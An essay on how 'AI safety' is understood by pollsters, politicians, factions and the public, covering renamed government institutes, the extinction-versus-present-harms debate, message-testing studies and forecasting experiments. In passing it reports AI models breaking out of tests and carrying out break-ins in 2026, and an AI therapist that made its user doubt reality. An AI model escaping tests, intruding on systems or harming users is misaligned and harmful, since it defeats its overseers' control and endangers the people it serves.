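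People support regulating AI even when they are asked about specific measures rather than "safety" in general. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults about five proposals for regulating AI that were before Congress, and about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Majorities of both parties favoured all of them, even though respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. A politician can't use these results to show that voters want some other measure that is also called safety.

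Translation makes the polls even harder to compare. English speakers often use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, as do the German *Sicherheit* and the Spanish *seguridad*. In German, the two halves of Gallup's question about "AI safety and data security" would sound much more alike. If a poll found that Chinese respondents want AI *anquan*, English speakers might think of alignment if the phrase were translated as "AI safety" and of hackers if it were translated as "AI security".

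Pollsters can avoid much of this by describing the harm. In the survey of Americans and Germans, respondents answered a question about measures to stop AI from producing "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content", with no mention of safety. That description still covers very different harms, including a recipe for a nerve agent and, for some respondents, a cruel joke.

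## How politicians and commentators use "AI safety"

In November 2023, Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. By mid-2025, both institutes and the summits had dropped the word "safety" from their names, but the institutes went on testing AI models for many of the same dangers.

### From Bletchley to Paris

The summit at Bletchley Park was mainly about catastrophe. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In a speech in London on the day the summit opened, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, argued that AI safety should cover threats to individuals as well as to humanity. She described an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" This wider meaning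 is the Safety conception, although Bostrom would not call the man's loss existential, since humanity would survive it.

Her successor, JD Vance, rejected the word at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, and that large companies may ask for safety rules to hold back smaller rivals. He also feared that governments would use rules on misinformation to silence people.

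Even so, Vance accepted that children should be protected from online predators, which he said is very different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government dislikes. A parent worried about predators could agree with the whole speech, but an alignment researcher who wants companies to slow down would disagree with parts of it.

France had called the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

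### The renamed institutes

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute three days after Vance's speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, though the timing made the new name look like a gesture to Washington. On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

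| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Tests of advanced models for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and research on loss of control | Tests of models under voluntary agreements with companies |
| Dropped or narrowed | No focus on bias or freedom of speech | Guidance on AI risks in general became guidance on security |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office | Assessing foreign AI systems, and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies |

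"Security" usually suggests protection against an attacker, so the British institute's new name fits misuse better than a system that goes wrong by itself. But the institute did not abandon the second danger, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

The American change is harder to interpret. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", although the old institute had no power to regulate and relied on voluntary agreements. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from safety to "secure innovation", and found it somewhat contradictory to promise innovators freedom from standards while holding them to national security standards. MacKenzie considered the core mission unchanged, in a post for an advocacy group titled *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety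 Institute* (2025) describes more attention to the potential of commercial AI and continued work on safety and vulnerabilities.

MacKenzie is right about the testing, but the list of risks also matters. The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are mostly dangers from people who misuse AI. The announcement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only by the AI systems of America's adversaries. Nobody has demonstrated an irrecoverable loss of control, and any demonstration would come too late to be useful, so a strict reading of "demonstrable" would exclude the danger that worries alignment researchers most. A looser reading would include its early signs, such as a model that breaks out of a test.

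### What 2026 added

CAISI's director left within days of being hired in April, and his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, still used the "AI safety" label a year after the government had dropped it. The Associated Press also used it in a November story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

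By then the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. According to ABC News, critics feared that the White House might alter or mute unwelcome findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. These changes probably matter more to the public than the centre's name does, because if the centre finds that a model helps people make nerve gas but publishes nothing, nobody outside the government can press the company to fix it.

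President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. He made the term official after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies at the end of September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). He then created a "Super Intelligence Force", as described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The State Department's order to use the term covered emails, speeches, websites and job titles, but not legal language or historical records, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026).

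*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The term also conflicts with usage in the AI safety community, where "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than any human. An American diplomat may now write that "super intelligence" translated a letter, while an alignment researcher may write that superintelligence could end the human race. A reader could reasonably conclude that both mean the same kind of system.

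### The factions and their labels

Journalists often explain arguments about AI by sorting people into camps. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, a story for the American public radio network NPR, Kaste introduces "AI Doomers" who want to "hit the brakes". He then says "researchers into AI safety" see a chance that a superhuman AI would quickly wipe people out. A listener new to the subject would conclude that AI safety is the study of extinction risk, which is the Catastrophic conception.

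ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a 2023 guide to the camps in the AI debate, lists "AI Safety" as the name of a faction. It notes that the phrase used to refer to practical problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Once a phrase names a faction, people outside the faction have a reason to avoid it, even if they work on making cars safer.

"Doomer" is misleading in a different way, because it suggests someone expects doom. The label fits Nate Soares, whom Kaste interviewed and who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, although even that title is conditional. It is a poor fit for a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She thinks humanity will probably be fine, and wants precautions for the same reason that people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. For people like her, "AI safety" means making sure, before anyone builds a very capable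 system, that it will stay under control.

Critics who focus on present harms tend to prefer words such as "ethics" and "accountability", partly because they think talk of extinction is a distraction. A forum post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, puts the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell in a camp most worried about AI and power. In their terms, a system is unsafe if a company can use it to wrongly refuse someone a loan or a job and nobody is held accountable. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined TESCREAL, an acronym for a group of philosophies they consider harmful. An article in Prospect, a British magazine, uses it for ideas that "doomers" share with "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The two groups disagree on policy, but both believe that AI will decide humanity's distant future.

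Accelerationists argue that delaying AI would do harm. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will lead to deaths it could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the slogans of what he saw as a long campaign against technology. The argument against delay is strong if AI would soon cure common diseases and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A patient with two years to live has good reason to want faster progress, but someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance would reply that caution could protect the patient's grandchildren.

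Populists opposed to the AI companies come from both left and right. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* mentions that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, ended up on the same side of an AI bill. In October 2025, Bannon and Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden, both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. As Washington now uses the word "superintelligence", that call would also prohibit chatbots. The main question for populists is who decides what is safe, and those who believe a company would say anything to sell its product put little trust in its assurances.

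These groups overlap. Vance shared the accelerationists' wish for faster development and the populists' distrust of large companies that ask for regulation. The guides also disagree about how many camps there are and who belongs in each. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) separates people concerned about far-future risks from people alarmed by chatbots and deepfakes. The forum post also describes three camps, but the one worried about power includes both Gebru and Klon Kitchen, a conservative national security analyst, whom few people would group together. The guides aren't neutral. Justen first gave his guide as a talk to new AI journalists, and he discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, which he calls "a major player in this story".

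### Where commentators' reasoning parts

*Why They Disagree*, first published in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, suggests that commentators disagree mostly about how AI will develop, although labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" imply a difference in temperament. Koçak and colleagues used language models to identify 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks, and the premises behind each one, in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

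The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for the premises that conflicted. They called a conflict a "root" if it did not depend on another conflict. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks catastrophic risks are manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. One root of their disagreement is the forecast of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Another is the causal question of whether many good AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one.

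| Average share of root disagreements | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values and definitions | 15% | 7% | 40% |

Relationships are the exception, because values and definitions carry more weight in disagreements about them. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion chatbot company Replika, argued that such chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner is the kind of good that matters, which no experiment could settle. The sample for relationships was small, however, so the difference could be due to chance.

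The other columns may be unreliable too. For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the models had to infer at least one premise that the guest left unstated. People often don't state their values, so the models may have missed some conflicts over values. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but their review did not cover the later comparisons. One host, who has a strong interest in technology, chose the guests.

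The method also misses some differences in how people use phrases like "AI safety", because the models compared guests only after sorting their conclusions by topic. Suppose one guest says that AI risk is serious and means extinction, and another says that it is exaggerated and means job losses. The study would put them under separate topics and never compare them, even though they are using "AI risk" differently. It therefore shows that people who are already discussing extinction seldom disagree because of definitions, but not how often people talk past each other because they have different risks in mind.

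Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about causes and forecasts could turn into conflicts over identity and values. New evidence is much less likely to change which side people take in such conflicts than to change their forecasts.

### The gap between liberals and conservatives

American opinion has moved in that direction. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, the share of liberals had risen to 61%, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged at 44%. In another YouGov survey that month, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

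Conservatives' concern held steady, when it should have fallen if Vance's speech and Trump's dismissal of the warnings had persuaded them to stop worrying. Without those signals, though, it might have risen as liberals' did. Liberals may have become more worried because a president they distrust was promoting AI and dining with the people who sell it. They may also have paid more attention to the incidents of 2026. A change of president would help to separate these explanations. If liberals' concern fell and conservatives' rose under a Democrat, much of the gap would be explained by who is president.

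### Whether the label is partisan

The YouGov questions did not mention "AI safety", so the gap between the parties is evidence of how people view the danger, not the phrase. People can disagree along party lines about how likely AI is to cause extinction and still agree that AI should be safe.

The phrase "AI safety" has lost favour with politicians on both the left and right. Trump's administration and Britain's centre-left Labour government have both dropped it. Politicians who avoid the phrase sometimes still address the subject. In September 2026, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", and TechSpot and ABC News both described the resulting agreement as a safety pact.

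Voters seem much less divided over the phrase "AI safety" than over extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, only 9% of Americans opposed independent "safety standards" for AI companies. Republicans make up somewhat under a third of American adults, so even if every opponent had been a Republican, about two-thirds of Republicans would not have opposed the standards. Gallup likewise found majorities in both parties for keeping rules on "AI safety and data security". But both questions attached "safety" to something concrete and popular, so neither tested how people react to "AI safety" as the name of a movement or cause, which is how Vance used it.

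Pollsters could test whether the term "AI safety" is partisan by describing one policy, such as outside tests of new models, to three randomly assigned groups. The description would call the policy "AI safety" for one group, "AI security" for another, and neither for the third. If the term is partisan, the gap in support between Republicans and Democrats should be wider in the "safety" group than in the other two.

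Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) asked some Americans whether "global warming" was happening and others whether "climate change" was. Among Republicans, 44% said yes to "global warming" and 60% to "climate change", while about 87% of Democrats said yes to either phrase. No comparable result seems to exist for "AI safety", so the claim that the phrase has become partisan rests mostly on what a few politicians have said about it.

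## Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

Critics often object that talk of human extinction, even when sincere, does damage by distracting people from harm that AI is already doing. Two volunteers who helped collect signatures for the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement wrote in TIME that this was the most common concern they had heard about the statement. Some people in the AI safety community worry about the opposite, that talk of AI's effects on jobs and children will push catastrophic risk off the agenda.

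### The distraction claim

The distraction claim has three premises.

1. People, newspapers and governments can attend to only a few problems at a time.
2. Stories about extinction take attention that present harms would otherwise get.
3. When present harms get less attention, people worry less about them, or governments do less to prevent them.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, but the second, that attention to extinction is taken from present harms, is less certain. Someone who reads an article about extinction instead of the football results takes no attention away from biased hiring software, and the article may start her interest in AI.

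The editors of the journal *Nature* claimed in 2023 that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms, and urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes a more political version of the argument to Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. They argue that the story of an imminent superintelligence distracts the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power already under way. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, though the committee did not rule out catastrophe.

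The worry that warnings of extinction crowd out present harms predates ChatGPT. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that the vivid stories in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best test of the claim so far is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

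Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms, others read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant they would be.

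The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The February and May experiments did not ask all the same questions, so the middle column shows which of them included each question.

| Rating (scale) | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
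| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that a few would look significant by luck. Both results in the top row and the +0.18 below them were still significant after the correction. People who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it. In February they also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if warnings of extinction distracted people from present harms.

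The exception is the −0.42 from May, when people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. That result only just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). It was probably a fluke, because the drop did not reappear in June, when the experiment was larger and each person rated every statement rather than one of each type. Still, the article's title is firmer than its conclusion, which is that there was no consistent evidence of distraction.

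The ratings also don't test the premise that attention is limited, because a participant could give every harm a 10. In June, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which suggests that they were not comparing the two. The distraction claim is about people who have to choose between harms, as when someone has one free evening to write to her representative. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded rankings and whether people signed a petition, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with months of news.

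A smaller experiment gave participants more to read. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. Their views on whether AI will replace human workers hardly changed, so the articles did not make that prospect seem less likely. But Hou and colleagues included these readers mainly to check that a text could change opinions at all, and they compared answers before and after reading rather than with a control group. They also asked different questions about safety testing each time, which may explain part of the drop in confidence.

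### Newspapers, funders and legislators

Worrying about extinction need not make a person worry less about fake videos, but a newspaper has limited space to cover both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether they affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review contrasts their result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

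The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. This produced trained people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Whether work on present harms lost money depends on what the donors would have funded instead. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic research, not to work on biased software. The competition for people is probably more direct, since a graduate who spends her week studying loss of control can't spend it auditing hiring software.

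Present harms also compete with one another for attention. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that researchers and companies overlook addiction to AI and the loss of skills, the harm that Americans mentioned most often in Pew's survey. It suggests that this is partly because the law pushes companies towards other problems, such as discrimination and hate speech, companies favour work in their economic interest, and damage to people's thinking is hard to pin down. These reasons would apply even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction, although the paper has not tested how much each one matters.

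Legislators have not obviously neglected present harms. California adopted its laws on catastrophic risk and companion chatbots two weeks apart. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the campaign group ControlAI used warnings about extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures in public. It also reports that Britain's AI bill has stalled, while the government has extended its online safety law to cover chatbots. If either concern was crowded out in Britain, it was catastrophic risk. But two cases can't settle the question, because nobody knows what either legislature would have done without the warnings.

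### The opposite worry

According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the AI safety community has long feared that taking up ordinary people's concerns could push existential risk out of legislation altogether. Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator who shares this fear, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He told Transformer that a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns may drop the one that should be central. He thinks the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

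This is the distraction claim in reverse. Suppose a legislator votes for a moratorium on data centres and a ban on romantic chatbots for children. She can then tell voters that she has dealt with AI, and she has less reason to spend time on a bill about systems that nobody can shut down.

Organisers who want a broader movement reply that extinction is not on most people's agenda, so broadening the movement would take little attention from it. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, said that people talk about jobs and surveillance because they feel those things now, and that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet". He expects Congress to pass AI laws regardless, and thinks they will reflect the concerns of whoever organises.

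### Which messages move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed argument for leading with everyday harms. They write that the public needs to be mobilised and try to find out how. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI. They consider extinction a real danger, so they had no obvious motive to find that messages about it fail.

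In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random. They chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not.

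Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Some theme had to come last, so extinction's ranking doesn't show that messages about it move nobody. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have averaged zero, neither good nor bad. A better-written message about extinction might have made a similar difference. The test also predates the incidents and warnings of 2026.

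Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings of extinction have little effect. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations come from studies of other subjects and that nobody has tested them directly in the case of AI.

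The paper also recommends whom to approach. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements. An algorithm grouped those with similar answers into 20 segments, and the paper concentrates on two of them.

- "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people, are educated, politically active and keen users of AI, but they fear for their own jobs.
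- "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are older, better off and socially progressive. They worry less about their own jobs than about future generations, and 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in war.

Seismic singled out segments partly because they were worried about AI and inclined to take civic action, which helps explain why they look easy to mobilise. The reported results of the October test do not include these segments' reactions to the messages.

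Extinction also ranked last in a British trial in March 2026. According to the forum post, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to set the most effective topic at 100, so the scores are not percentages of people. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

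The two tests gave similar results for extinction but differed on which message works best. Jobs came top in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but well behind the environment in the British one. Social Change Lab, like Seismic, is looking for messages that work. Its funding proposal for such experiments, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, included a planned workshop for practitioners.

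Making a danger seem close may not be enough to alarm people either. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told some Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026 and others that it would arrive in 2030 or 2060. Those given the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed. But a date is fairly abstract, and a story about a particular person who lost her job might have alarmed people more.

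### Whether concern carries over

Someone who fears extinction has reason to campaign about jobs and children only if this also helps to prevent catastrophe. Such campaigns could change public opinion, if parents alarmed by their children's chatbots start to ask what else AI companies can't control. They could also lead to laws that are written to protect children but restrain more dangerous systems too.

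No published experiment seems to have been designed to test whether opinion carries over in this way. Hoes and Gilardi's data could be used to test it, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks, but their article covers only the effects of the extinction headlines. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people who have one worry about AI usually have others. That could be true without one worry causing another, since some people worry more than others.

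The evidence from message testing is mixed. The script that worked well for Engagious started with current problems and built up to catastrophe, but no group heard the part about catastrophe alone. The FrameWorks Institute's definition of AI, by contrast, seemed to calm fears of a takeover. The effect may therefore depend on what people hear about present harms. A message that companies release products they don't understand leads naturally to the idea of losing control of AI, while a message that AI is only a tool in the wrong hands leads away from that idea.

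Trippenbach and colleagues argue that suicides linked to chatbots could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risk. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, which criticizes extinction warnings, also argues that work on pressing problems can reduce existential risk without anyone making that risk a global priority.

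Trippenbach and colleagues call this outcome "contingent" and warn that campaigns could stall at age limits or parental controls. California's chatbot laws contain both kinds of rule. Reminders to take a break do nothing to prevent an engineered pandemic, and an independent audit for child safety would not detect that danger either. But once companies have to admit outside auditors, legislators can add checks for dangerous biology more easily than they could create audits from nothing.

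## Whether the difference is a misunderstanding

Alignment researchers and the general public could differ over AI risk because the public lacks information, because the two groups value different things, or because they use the same words for different subjects. The remedy depends on the explanation. A course on alignment might help people who lack information. It would do little to change the priorities of a mother who understands the argument but cares more about her son's schooling, or to settle a disagreement between two people who mean different things by "safety".

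### The deficit model

The deficit model is the view that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge. The National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), an American review of research on science communication, calls it the most widely held model of what audiences need, but says it is wrong. People may already understand what scientists know and still disagree, because they also consider their own goals, needs and values. The review says that people sometimes need more information, but that information alone is often not enough.

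AI researchers tend to hold a deficit model of the public, according to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's report on the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. Researchers in universities, firms and the public sector were about equally likely to agree that most people do not understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

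The idea that the public's views on AI come from a lack of knowledge can lead to opposite conclusions about what more knowledge would do. A developer may think people fear AI because they don't know how it works and would calm down if they did. An alignment researcher may think people worry about the wrong things and would be more alarmed if they had heard of instrumental convergence.

The model explains the difference only if the public ranks the risks differently from experts, the experts' ranking comes from better knowledge, and people who gained that knowledge would agree with the experts. The first condition is doubtful, since AI researchers in general chose the same top three harms as the British public. The AI safety community does rank the risks differently, but it also disagrees with many other AI researchers.

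Whether the AI safety community knows better depends on the kind of knowledge. Safety researchers in Field's survey knew more than other experts about AI safety theory, but slightly less about everyday machine learning concepts. Neither group has a record of past AI catastrophes to count. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. It illustrates the difference with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. A person could reasonably answer "one in six" if asked how confident to be that a star will come up, or "four in six" if asked whether one could. Two experts who know the same facts about AI might likewise give very different figures.

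### What happens when people learn more

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares report the results of an audience survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event.

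They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) kept their original answer. The table shows who changed theirs, excluding the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

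| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, people who knew the argument well gave about the same estimates as people who hardly knew it. If knowledge made people more worried, the well-informed should have arrived more worried. The people who knew least changed most, which seems to support the deficit model, but they had just heard the argument from one of its best-known advocates and had little time to look for objections. The event also moved the groups apart, because afterwards the newcomers tended to give higher estimates than the people who had known more to begin with.

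This audience can't stand in for the public, because people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are unusual. Newcomers who weren't already worried may have stayed at home, which would hide a real link between knowledge and concern. The survey had no comparison group and didn't question the audience again a month later. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher figure after the talk, and the speaker co-wrote the study. The ten "experts" were self-described, and only two of them changed their answer. The survey is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can change receptive newcomers' views, but weak evidence about what the public would think if it knew more.

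Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%. They cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed, and a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. The samples and dates differ, but if people rejected the statement mainly out of ignorance, Harvard students would probably not agree less often than voters.

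A much more demanding test took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The 11 sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 concerned participants were AI risk experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community.

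| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The groups hardly converged, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Lack of effort is unlikely to be the reason, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well.

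The two groups also agreed about much of the future. Both gave a median probability of about 90% that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would do humanity severe harm, which included extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery.

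The Forecasting Research Institute traces part of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 are closer to such a demonstration than anything the participants could have seen in 2023, so repeating the project might produce more agreement.

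The results come from only 22 people, so they may not apply to other experts, let alone to the public. But if people who have studied the subject for weeks can still differ by a factor of more than a hundred, a member of the public who rejects the catastrophic argument hasn't necessarily misunderstood it.

Everyday familiarity with AI doesn't reliably lead people to agree about it either. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, finds that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it but can be more worried about particular risks. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults. The youngest adults were the most likely to use AI regularly, but they thought it had more risks than benefits and were more likely than older people to limit their use of it. The report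 adds that a lack of skills is not why people choose not to use AI.

### What people count as a loss

O'Donovan and colleagues define risks as possible threats to things people value. By this definition, two people who agree on all the facts can still list different risks. A teacher who thinks pupils lose something when a chatbot writes their essays won't change her mind by learning more about how chatbots work, because she isn't mistaken about chatbots.

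Many people also value having a choice. In the King's College London survey, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI, and 42% deliberately limited how much they used it. Kate Devlin, who co-wrote the report, argues that people need to be able to choose when AI is applied and to opt out where it matters. A patient whose doctor uses AI without asking may object even if the diagnosis is good.

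Concerns about fairness are similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) surveyed more than 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022, and 64% were concerned that employers would rely too heavily on AI rather than professional judgement when recruiting. People also worried that AI would overlook individual circumstances and that nobody would be accountable for its decisions. Someone turned down for a job by a more accurate system may still want to know why and to have a person answer for it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers were less concerned than the British public about having such decisions explained.

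But the public's and researchers' values don't differ on everything. For instance, 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers thought companies should need explicit permission to train AI on people's text or images. So did 37% of the British public, but a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Without those answers, the share is close to half in all three groups.

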